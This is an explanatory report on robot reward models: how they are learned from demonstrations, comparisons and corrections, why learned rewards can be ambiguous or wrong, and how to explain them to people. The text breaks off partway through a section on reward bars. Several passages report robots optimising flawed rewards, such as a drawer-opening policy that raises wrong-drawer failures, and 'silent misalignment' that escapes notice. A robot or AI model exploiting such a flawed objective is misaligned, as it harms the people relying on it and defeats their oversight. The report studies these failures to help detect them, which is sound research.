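# Communicating a robot's values and reward models to people, and the effect on trust and alignment

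## What a robot's reward model is, and what it means to make it understandable

A robot that plans its own movements needs a rule for telling better movements from worse ones. In much of robotics, that rule is a reward function, a formula that scores states or actions. The robot tries to maximize its total score. Engineers can write the formula by hand, but often the robot estimates it from people's behaviour, and the estimate may be wrong. Research on communicating robot objectives aims to show people what the formula rewards, so that they can predict what the robot will do and correct it if its objective is wrong.

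Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee from one end of a desk to the other, and someone's open laptop lies near the straight line between them. Each route's score is its length in metres, plus a penalty c if the cup passes close to the laptop, and lower scores are better. The true c, the one the laptop's owner would choose, is 0.5. The straight route is 1.0 m long and passes close to the laptop, so it scores 1.5. A 1.3 m detour keeps clear of the laptop and scores 1.3, so the arm should take it. The arm should take a detour unless it adds more than half a metre, so c is easiest to understand as the most extra distance worth travelling to keep coffee away from the laptop.

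Reward is cost with a minus sign. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, such as a single path of the cup across the desk, and a policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that the reward may depend on (here, distance covered and close passes). A weight is a number for how much a feature counts relative to the others. With the features in a list φ(s) and the weights in a matching list w, the reward in state s is

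R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s).

For the coffee arm, φ₁ is the distance covered since the previous moment, φ₂ is 1 at the moment the cup enters the zone around the laptop and 0 otherwise, and the weights are w = (−1, −0.5). The total reward over the whole trajectory is −1.5 for the straight route and −1.3 for the detour.

This linear form is standard in the field. It restricts less than it seems to, because the features can be arbitrarily complex, as Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. But somebody has to supply the features. If φ contained no feature for the laptop, no choice of weights could make the arm avoid it.

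### Reward, value and values

The phrase "the robot's values" can refer to different things. A value function, in the technical sense, gives the total reward the robot can expect from a given situation onwards if it acts well. The coffee arm's value starts at −1.3, because the detour is the best route available. If a box blocks the detour, the value drops to −1.5, although the reward function has not changed. An arm with c = 2 would also start at −1.3 on the unblocked desk. So a person who sees only the value function learns how much reward the robot can expect, but little about what it is trying to do.

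Values in the ordinary moral sense are what the people in the office care about and could give reasons for, such as unsaved work, other people's property, and keeping hot liquid away from their keyboards. A reward function can encode the trade-offs that follow from these values. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories, which is most of what one wants from a coffee robot. But it leaves out the reasons behind the ordering and whose ordering it is, and the latter matters if the person waiting for the coffee would have set c at 0.1. A value function adds neither, since it follows from the reward and the layout of the desk.

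In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) think the shortfall goes deeper. A static reward function cannot fully capture what people want, because their satisfaction depends on history and expectation. For example, people tend to prefer a robot that is improving to one that is getting worse, even when the total output is identical. The proposed remedy is still a reward function, but it adds the person's state of mind to the state and a term for satisfaction to the score. The objection therefore applies only to fixed rewards defined over the task alone. For the coffee arm, value alignment is the more modest goal of agreement between what a robot optimises and what the people concerned want.

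### How a robot learns a reward from people

A reward model is a reward function learned from data. Inferring one from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The robot could instead copy the person's policy directly. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that copying needs no model of how people choose, but it reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes and transfers poorly to new conditions, whereas a learned reward is meant to capture why the behaviour was good.

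*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a robot can interpret demonstrations, comparisons and corrections using the same method. The robot lists the options the person had and translates each into a robot trajectory. It assumes that the person was more likely to pick options with higher reward, then shifts its belief towards the reward functions that make the actual pick likely.

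The recipe is easiest to see with a comparison. A preference query shows the person two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and asks which is better. The model of the answer is

P(person picks τ₁) = exp(β·R(τ₁)) / [exp(β·R(τ₁)) + exp(β·R(τ₂))],

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Take β = 5. Someone whose true c is 0.5 will prefer the 1.3 m detour to the straight route about 73% of the time, and someone whose c is 0.1 will do so about 27% of the time. One vote for the detour therefore makes 0.5 some 2.7 times more plausible, relative to 0.1, than it was before. With perfectly reliable answers things go faster: a person who accepts a 1.3 m detour and refuses a 1.6 m one must have a c between 0.3 and 0.6.

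When a person demonstrates a task by guiding the arm by hand, the robot treats the demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories they could have produced. A demonstration is usually more informative than one comparison, but the robot has to assume what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption leads to worse inference. A correction is a push on the moving arm. The robot spreads the push smoothly along its planned path, keeping the end points fixed, and treats the resulting path as better than those that other pushes would have produced. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this choice model with linear rewards. Other recent reward models are large neural networks that score camera images against a written instruction, with no short list of weights to read.

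### How a wrong reward model escapes notice

All this works only if the person's behaviour contains the information, and sometimes it doesn't. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a case almost identical to the coffee arm, in which a person demonstrates how to carry a cup, concentrates on keeping it upright, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The paper gives each feature its own reliability βᵢ, so that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ)). Because only the product βᵢwᵢ appears, a person who does not care about the laptop (wᵢ = 0) and a person who cares but was not attending to it (βᵢ = 0) produce the same distribution of demonstrations, and the robot cannot tell them apart however much more data of the same kind it gets. If the person does care, the distance to the laptop is an underspecified feature, meaning one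 that matters to them but that their teaching left unclear.

Corrections have a different ambiguity. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the point of the drag. When they placed an irrelevant cup beside the laptop and taught by moving the robot, every model they tried attached the cost to the area where the two objects had originally stood, and none of them learned that the laptop was what mattered. (The authors generated the corrections themselves, so how often real users would cause this is an open question.)

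Checking whether a reward model predicts held-out preference data can miss such errors. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran this test with about 52,000 synthetic preferences generated from a known true reward. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly, yet the policy trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. For a robot that scratches an itch, the learned reward was 92.8% accurate, but its policy succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for the true reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, and it scored a spoon behind the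 patient's head higher than one in the mouth.

A low success rate would at least reveal that failure, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that it would not. A simulated robot was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. On a real arm, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% while wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled, from 8.3% to 24.2%, and training on a true signal of task completion produced no such jump. Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot had made little progress with anything. When a success was compared with a wrong-drawer failure, Robometer scored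 the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The two usual measures, accuracy and success rate, would have looked good to an engineer, but someone who knew that the model rewarded opening drawers, more or less regardless of which drawer, would have known what to look for.

### What understanding adds to watching

Suppose the coffee arm has learned c = 0.2. On a tidy desk the clear route is only 1.1 m long, and an arm with either penalty takes it, so the owner could watch for a week and see nothing wrong. Then someone puts a printer on the desk, and the shortest clear route grows to 1.3 m. The arm now carries the coffee past the laptop, because 1.0 + 0.2 is less than 1.3. A person who knew that the arm would go only 20 cm out of its way to avoid the laptop could have predicted this and objected on the first day.

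Huang and colleagues make the same argument about self-driving cars. A car alone on a highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it trades safety against efficiency, so a passenger who has seen it drive only on empty roads has learned almost nothing about how it will merge in traffic. They add that users need only an implicit, qualitative grasp of the trade-offs and don't have to be able to write down the objective. That is probably enough for a passenger, but it may not be for someone like the laptop owner, who needs at least a rough idea of how large c is, since "it avoids laptops" is a fair qualitative description of both arms.

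A person who knows c may still not know what the arm will do. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, observe that people may understand every feature and weight but be unable to turn them into a plan. So there are two kinds of understanding to aim for. Feature understanding is how well a person knows which features count and how much, and policy understanding is how well they can work out what the reward makes the robot do. Sanneman (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, found that agreement about rewards in data from human subjects separated into matching feature and policy components.

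A reward explanation is anything that conveys the reward function to a person, whether in words, numbers, pictures or behaviour. It is faithful if it matches what determines the robot's behaviour. For example, the explanation "I keep away from laptops" would reassure the owner of the arm with c = 0.2, but it would be false once the printer arrives.

### Teaching in both directions

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. To close the gap, the person teaches, the robot shows what it has inferred, and the person compares this with what they meant and corrects it. They repeat this as needed. Sanneman and Shah (2023) call this process transparent value alignment. For example, the coffee arm's owner gives three demonstrations,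 the arm reports that it would go up to 20 cm out of its way to avoid the laptop, and the owner replies that the limit should be about half a metre. Without the report, the owner would have had no reason to keep teaching after the third demonstration.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the theoretical case for the loop. It models value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The paper proves that simply doing the task as well as possible is not, in general, the human's optimal strategy, because acting in a way that teaches the robot can lead to a higher reward.

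How much a person gains by teaching a robot deliberately depends on knowing what the robot currently believes. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) measured this in a small cooking game with four recipes and a simulated human. When the human chose actions in light of the robot's current belief, and the robot interpreted them with that in mind, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time. When the human ignored the robot's belief, they succeeded 46% of the time. The simulated human could infer that belief with some noise, but real people may not be able to, which is why Sanneman and Shah want the robot to report it. The results show how much this knowledge helps in a toy problem, but whether an explanation can give it to a person has to be tested separately.

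### Who needs to know what

The person teaching the robot needs the most detail: which features the robot is using, roughly what weights it has inferred, and where it is unsure. The robot should describe its uncertainty in terms the teacher can act on. For example, Merker and colleagues' robot states that it is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop, then asks for demonstrations that address this uncertainty.

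A co-worker at the same desk has less use for the weights. They want to know whether the arm will swing across their side if they put a box down, so policy understanding matters more. They also have their own job to do, and explanations add to their workload, the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) warn that people who get too much information may process only part of it, or none.

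A bystander has only a few seconds to understand what a robot is doing, and no training. The closest worked-out parallel is self-driving cars. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts an earlier framework by Sanneman and Shah to people inside and outside the vehicle, and sorts their needs into what the car is doing, why, and what it will do next. For someone walking past a desk while a robot holds a cup above it, the "why" is probably less urgent than the other two.

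An auditor or regulator may never see the desk, so they need evidence that covers many desks and that someone else can check. The IEEE, an engineering standards body, has a transparency standard for this purpose, P7001, which sets out measurable, testable levels, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The auditor may need to know less about c than the teacher does. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) distinguishes checking whether a robot is aligned from finding its exact reward function, and a well-chosen set of test desks could show that c is high enough without determining its exact value.

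### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does, whether that is accepting, checking, overriding or ignoring the robot. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how trustworthy the robot is.

Researchers do not all use these words in the same way, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed definition of trust. The distinctions are still worth keeping. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) argued that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the machine is impractical, as it will be for nearly everyone who encounters a robot. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies tend to measure calibration and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for instance by counting how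 often people follow the machine's advice. That count rises when people rely more on a robot, whether the robot is good or bad. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), writing about legal software, instead measures how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

An owner with calibrated trust in the arm with c = 0.2 would leave the laptop open on the tidy desk but move it when the printer arrived.

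## Finding out what the robot actually optimises

People need an accurate description of a robot's objective before they can explain it to others. This seems easy for the coffee arm, because its reward function has only two weights, −1 for distance and −0.5 for a close pass, and the owner could simply share them.

The label would mislead, because the weights can change without changing what the arm does. If an engineer doubles both weights, the straight route scores −3.0 and the detour −2.6, and the arm still takes the detour. If the engineer measures distance in centimetres, the weights become −0.01 for distance and −0.5 for the laptop, and a reader might conclude that the laptop counts fifty times as much as distance. Only the trade-off between distance and close passes stays the same after both changes, with one close pass counting as much as half a metre of extra path. A reward decomposition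 chart, which splits a route's score into the part that comes from each feature, needs the same care over units.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave the best policy as it was. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is one such change. Another is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, add

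γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward (for the coffee arm it is 1). Over a whole trajectory nearly everything cancels, because the robot gains Φ of a state on arriving there and loses it again on leaving. Only the values at the two ends remain, and every route across the desk has the same two ends. The paper also shows that no other change is safe in general: unless one knows more about the environment, it may alter the best policy.

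Engineers use shaping to give a learning robot hints along the way, but it makes the reward harder for people to interpret. Let Φ be 0.5 while the cup is inside the zone around the laptop and 0 elsewhere. When the cup enters the zone, the extra 0.5 cancels the penalty, and when it leaves, the arm loses 0.5. The straight route still scores −1.5 in total and the detour −1.3. But a map of this reward would show no penalty for bringing coffee up to the laptop and a penalty for taking it away, so a sensible person would conclude that the arm is trying to keep the coffee there.

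How much of this ambiguity remains depends on how the robot learned its reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examined what each kind of teaching would leave ambiguous even with unlimited data. Demonstrations by someone who usually, but not always, takes the better action cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. They also cannot distinguish between rewards that are divided differently among an action's possible outcomes but have the same average.

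Suppose that carrying coffee past the laptop causes a spill one time in ten. A reward function that charges 5 for a spill and one that charges 0.5 for every pass have the same average cost, so they produce the same demonstrations. Now put a lid on the cup, so that it can't spill. An arm with the spill penalty goes straight past the laptop, while an arm with the pass penalty still takes the detour. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If enough of the robot's actions have different effects in the new environment, the learned reward can be almost anything there. (The theorem needs rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as the spill penalty does.)

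Comparisons of whole trajectories settle more questions, including the one about spills. Imperfect answers are more informative than perfect ones. If an owner prefers the detour every time, the robot learns only that the detour is better. If the owner prefers it 73% of the time, the robot can also work out how much better it is, but only if it already knows β, the reliability of the owner's answers.

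More recent work has not removed these limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends them from small models with finitely many states to models with continuous states, such as the positions and velocities of a real robot arm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the ambiguity as "not a quirk of any particular estimator", so a better learning algorithm won't remove it.

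Most of the ambiguity is harmless while the robot stays in the environment where it learned. For changed environments, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests working out which actions an agent might take under any of the world models that fit its past behaviour, without trying to single out one model. For an arm that learned from demonstrations with open cups, the accurate report would be that it may or may not move past the laptop when the cup has a lid, which is less satisfying than a weight.

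### Reading a reward model that is a neural network

An engineer could test a reward model that scores camera images by training a policy on it and watching how the robot behaves. But training takes a lot of compute, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. If the robot then does badly, it is unclear whether the reward model or the training is at fault. So researchers have tried to examine the reward model directly.

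Saliency methods measure which parts of the input affect the reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used two of them. One computes the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel, and the other blurs a patch of the image and records how much the reward changes. They tried the gradient method on a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The reward model receives an image from before each move and one from after it. It should need the earlier image to locate the goal, because the agent covers the goal on arrival, but the gradient was concentrated almost entirely on the later image.

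Michaud and colleagues guessed that the reward model had learned to output 1 whenever it saw no goal, and they tested this with images they made by hand. The model output about 1 when there was no goal, about 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one, and a large negative number when there were many goals. This confirmed the guess and showed that the model had learned the wrong rule. Yet a policy trained on it in the grid with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. A saliency map shows which parts of an image change the score, but those parts may have no effect on behaviour. The wrong rule would matter in a grid containing an object that removes the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

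Saliency also shows locations, but people usually want to know which features matter. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) regresses the scores of reward models for text on labelled features, desired and undesired, to estimate how strongly the model rewards each. The same could be done for a robot by regressing the scores of many videos on route length and close passes. The ratio of the two coefficients would again be an exchange rate, but the regression would cover only features that somebody had thought to measure.

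Because many reward functions are equivalent, Jenner and Gleave search among them for the one that is easiest to read. Their method varies Φ to make the shaped reward either sparse (close to zero nearly everywhere) or smooth (changing little from one step to the next). When they added complicated shaping to a simple gridworld reward, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy. In a second task, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the method gave clean results on shaped versions of the true reward, so they concluded that the noise left in the learned reward probably reflected real errors. That is useful to know, but the method doesn't produce a description of the reward. The simplest version is also not always the natural one. For example, a sparsity measure would score a coffee reward that penalises entering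 the laptop's zone about the same as one that penalises leaving it, since both apply the penalty once per pass.

### Rewards built to be readable

Another approach is to learn a readable reward from the start. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) proposed learning a decision tree from preferences, in which each branch tests a yes-or-no condition on a feature and each leaf holds a reward. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared such trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks, using 1,000 synthetic preferences. It measured how much performance was lost by using a learned reward instead of the true one, on a scale where a random policy scores 1. The better kind of tree had median losses of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05, while the networks' losses were all within 0.03 of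 zero.

That modest sacrifice makes the result readable. A 17-leaf tree for chasing another aircraft contained the correct rule against flying below an altitude of 50. It lacked the ideal following distance of 20, as the lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used some features that were not part of the true reward.

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) gives an example of a fault that people could find by reading the learned reward but could miss by watching the robot. The task is to balance a pole on a cart without running off the track. The reward, a decision tree, was learned from preferences over random movements. In these the pole usually falls long before the cart nears the edge, so the preferences contained almost no information about the edge. A policy trained on the learned tree scored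 200 out of 200 from the usual starting position. From a start near the edge it scored 7.7, against 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. The tree had only three questions, mostly about the pole's angle, and none clearly served to keep the cart on the track, so a reader could have spotted the fault before anyone trained a policy.

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. The coffee arm with c = 0.2 on a tidy desk is in the same situation. Their results on harder tasks were mixed. They found deeper trees difficult to interpret, and on Atari games the best scores generally came from averaging over all the leaves, so no single path through the tree explains a reward.

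### Counterfactual trajectories

Another approach leaves the network as it is and shows people how its score changes with the path. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents two partial trajectories that start in the same state, each with its average reward per step. For the coffee arm, these could be a path that passes the laptop and one that goes around it.

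1. Train a policy on the learned reward and record a complete trajectory.
2. At each state along it, generate an alternative continuation.
3. Score each pair of original and alternative on six criteria. *Validity* is the size of the difference in reward. *Proximity* is how similar the two paths are. *Diversity* is how much the pair differs from pairs already shown. *State importance* is high if the pair starts where the policy strongly favours some actions over others. *Realisticness* is high if the alternative earns a lot compared with the original, so that a trained policy might plausibly do it. *Sparsity* favours short paths.
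4. Rescale each criterion to lie between 0 and 1, add them up using a set of weights, and show the pair with the highest total.

One chooses the weights by trying many random sets and keeping the one whose explanations teach the recipient most. Wehner and colleagues wrote two algorithms for the second step. "Deviate and Continue" forces a few departures from the original path and then follows the policy. The other adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to try many continuations and spend more effort on the promising ones. Random continuations served as a baseline.

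The researchers tested this in a simulated burning building, where an agent earns a reward of 10 for each of seven people it rescues and 1 for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. They trained a reward model on 1,000 expert demonstrations. The evaluation used a neural network in place of people. The network was trained on 800 explanations from one algorithm, with each path summarised by 46 hand-made features, to predict the average reward of each path in a pair and the difference between the two. The researchers then measured how well its predictions correlated with the reward model's scores on 600 unseen pairs, pooled from all three algorithms.

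Tree search gave the most informative explanations, followed by Deviate and Continue, with random paths far behind. Tree search was also the slowest, taking about 15 seconds per explanation against 5.5 for Deviate and Continue. But no correlation exceeded 0.60, which leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Among several possible reasons, Wehner and colleagues suggest that the reward model was noisy and often scored similar situations differently. The most informative explanations were associated with a high weight on validity, while a high weight on sparsity helped little or not at all. The sparsity result may not apply to people, who can compare only a few things at once.

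The test would not reveal that the format can misrepresent which route the robot prefers. Both algorithms cut the original path to the same length as the alternative, so the two can stop at different places. For example, if the coffee arm has c = 0.2 and both routes stop after ten steps of 10 cm, the straight route has arrived, with an average of −0.12 per step. The detour has averaged −0.10 but still has 30 cm to go. The pair suggests that the arm favours the detour, when it actually goes straight. Showing complete routes with total scores would avoid this.

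### Robots with no reward at run time

Many current robots run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a network need not compute any score while the robot works. If the developers trained it only to imitate demonstrations, there is no objective to describe, and they can report only what the demonstrations contained and how the robot behaves.

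But imitation is often only the first stage. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes two later uses of a reward model. Developers can train the network further to maximise the model's scores, or the robot can generate several candidate actions while it works and carry out the one that scores highest. In the second case, the robot does use a reward at run time. Developers can describe the reward model in either case, but if they used it only in training, they should add that the robot may not have learned everything the model rewards.

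Anyone explaining a reward model also needs to say what its score means. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 methods and found that "reward" refers to quite different quantities. A score of 0.8 might be the probability that the task is done, the fraction of the task completed or the return that the robot can still expect. They also tested 27 of these evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them. Moment-by-moment scores tracked how far along the attempt was more than whether the task's conditions held. No evaluator warned when the camera view it needed was missing.

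Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, because failures are costly to collect and researchers tend to throw them away, so reward models learn to recognise progress but not the mistakes that spoil it. They compared three reward models with the judgements of human evaluators who had watched real robots. On picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of attempts the same way as the humans 72–77% of the time. On tool use the figure was 52–62%, where guessing would give 50%. In a video from their laboratory, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores.

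They then added examples of failure to the prompt of one model, GVL, which uses a general-purpose vision-language model to score video frames. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Pouring and tool use required videos with a score for every moment, which improved accuracy by about 10%.

There is fairly strong evidence that these models over-reward bad behaviour, but weaker evidence for the remedy. It was tested on one model, using examples of failures from the same tasks as the test, and may not work for failures that nobody has filmed.

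Another possible explanation is that the models lack information, because cameras don't record force or touch, but Tian and colleagues reply that humans can judge the same behaviour accurately without those signals. Another proposal is to have reward models estimate their own uncertainty. But a model that has seen only successes has little basis for estimating how often it mistakes failure for success. Tian and colleagues are more sympathetic to formal, checkable reward rules, which need less data but have been hard to scale to open-ended settings. Whichever remedy works best, anyone describing one of these reward models should list the failures it was tested on.

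### Reward code and written rules

Some objectives for modern robots are already readable. Systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward prompt a language model to write a reward function as program code for each task. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model starts from an expert's behaviour and proposes and refines reward programs until one accounts for it. People can inspect the resulting code, which is an advantage over a neural network, but the problem of equivalent rewards remains. A line of Python that penalises the arm for moving coffee away from a laptop is just as misleading as a map that shows the same penalty.

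Developers can also give a robot rules in ordinary language. Google DeepMind has published lists of such rules, called robot constitutions, and a benchmark for testing them, called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that automatic amendments can improve the benchmark performance of both machine-generated and human-written constitutions.

In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's report on its robot models, this benchmark consists of questions about images and text, and the score is how often the model's yes-or-no answers match human judgements of safety. The version in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds video and questions about physical constraints, but it also tests whether models understand risks. A model could correctly answer that holding coffee over a laptop is unsafe while the arm it controls does that. The scores are therefore evidence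 that a robot's model can apply the rules to a described scene, but only weak evidence that the robot follows them.

In the video with the lid and the bowl, the robot broke a rule that was in its instruction, and the reward models missed the violation. One video can't show how often this happens. Besides written rules, Google's robots have lower-level safety systems such as collision avoidance. A constitution is therefore best presented to users as what the developers told the robot to do, alongside any measurements of how it actually behaves.

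### Checking a description against the robot

Some checks for faithfulness need only the reward model. An engineer can double the reward, or add shaping, and generate the description again. If the description changes, it depended on a detail of the formula that doesn't affect what the robot optimises. The engineer can also edit the input. Replacing the laptop with a bare patch of desk should change the score for a movement that passes close to that spot, but changing the colour of the wall should not. Liang and colleagues' tests suggest further cases: a robot that moves without achieving anything, one that puts the object in the wrong place, one that succeeds and then undoes its success, and a camera that can't see the result.

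The most important check is whether an engineer can use the description to predict what the robot does in new scenes. Suppose the description is that the arm will go up to 20 cm out of its way to avoid a laptop. The engineer sets up desks that the arm has not seen, writes down the route it should take on each, and then runs it. On the tidy desk, where the detour adds only 10 cm, the arm would avoid the laptop whether c was 0.2 or 0.5. If the detour added 30 cm, the arm would take it only if c was 0.5. Detours of 18 and 22 cm test the 20 cm figure itself. Some desks should also break the usual associations, for example with a lid on the cup or the laptop in an unfamiliar corner.

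The results need a baseline, because if the arm takes the detour on 90% of ordinary desks, the useless description "it always takes the detour" will be right 90% of the time. They also need enough trials. Twenty correct predictions on twenty randomly chosen desks are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 14%. Sixty out of sixty lowers that limit to about 5%.

When a prediction fails, the engineer can use the reward model to score both the predicted route and the one the arm took. If the predicted route scores higher, the description of the reward is right about this desk, and the arm is failing to maximise the reward. If the route taken scores higher, the description is wrong.

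## Describing the objective in words, numbers and diagrams

An engineer who can predict the arm's routes still has to decide what to tell its owner. The most direct option is to state the objective, so the owner doesn't have to infer it from the arm's behavior. But the engineer can state even a small reward function in several ways, and some of them leave out information the owner needs to predict a route.

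Two features are too few to show the differences, so suppose the desk also holds a phone, a notebook and a newspaper, and the arm has a penalty for carrying coffee close to each. Here are five versions of its objective, roughly from most to least detailed.

| Format | What the owner reads |
|---|---|
| Full list | Each metre travelled: −1. Each close pass: laptop −0.5, phone −0.4, notebook −0.2, newspaper −0.1. |
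| Exchange rates | The arm will go up to 50 cm out of its way to avoid the laptop, 40 cm for the phone, 20 cm for the notebook and 10 cm for the newspaper. |
| Grouped features | The arm will go about 45 cm out of its way to avoid electronics and about 15 cm to avoid paper. |
| Ranking | The arm avoids the laptop most, then the phone, the notebook and the newspaper. |
| Plain sentence | The arm takes a longer route to keep coffee away from your things, especially electronics. |

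The exchange rates contain everything in the full list that affects the arm's route, so the list is mainly useful to someone who wants to check the code.

Grouping features (researchers call the groups abstractions) keeps the sizes of the penalties but no longer distinguishes the objects within a group. The owner will predict the wrong route only on certain desks, such as one where avoiding the laptop adds between 45 and 50 cm. A ranking lists each object separately but doesn't show how large its penalty is. An arm with half of each penalty would have the same ranking, yet it would carry coffee past the laptop to save 30 cm. Distance can't be ranked, because a metre of travel counts for more than passing the laptop and a centimetre counts for less.

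The plain sentence is vague because it has no numbers, not because it uses ordinary language, which the exchange rates also use.

### Splitting a choice into its parts

All five versions describe the objective in general, whereas reward decomposition explains a single choice by showing how much each component of the reward contributed to it. For example, the desk might again have only the laptop on it, with the shortest clear route now 1.4 m long.

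| Route | Length | Laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Detour | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Detour minus straight | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The detour loses 0.4 for being longer and gains 0.5 for avoiding the laptop, so the arm takes it. The last row is a reward difference explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If the detour also gained 0.1 for avoiding a newspaper, the shorter version would still list only the laptop, because that 0.5 alone outweighs the 0.4 loss.

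For a robot that learns by trial and error, these numbers are forecasts. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward the robot expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If the reward is a sum of components, the forecast is too:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c covers only rewards of type c. A chart can then show one bar per component for each action.

The bars make sense only if every component is calculated for the same future actions. Suppose the arm has just lifted the cup and could still take either route. If the length component were calculated for the straight route (−1.0) and the laptop component for the detour (0), they would add up to −1.0, a better score than any route on the desk can get. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations*, avoid this by updating every component with the action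 that is best overall.

They applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects, with one component for shape and one for colour. They explained the arm's choice of object rather than its individual movements, because a movement to the left could be the start of reaching for any of several objects. In one example, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one because the blue cube's advantage on colour (0.557 against 0.017) was larger than the red cube's advantage on shape (0.745 against 0.516).

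Component bars don't show when the robot expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the forecast by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) gives a separate forecast for each component at each future moment. For the coffee arm, this would show when the cup is due to pass the laptop. A co-worker about to reach across the desk may care more about that timing than about the size of the penalty.

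### What people learn from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. An agent played a simple strategy game with 14 decision points, and at each one it had to attack one of four areas of a map. Its reward had six components, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Participants predicted each attack and then saw what the agent did.

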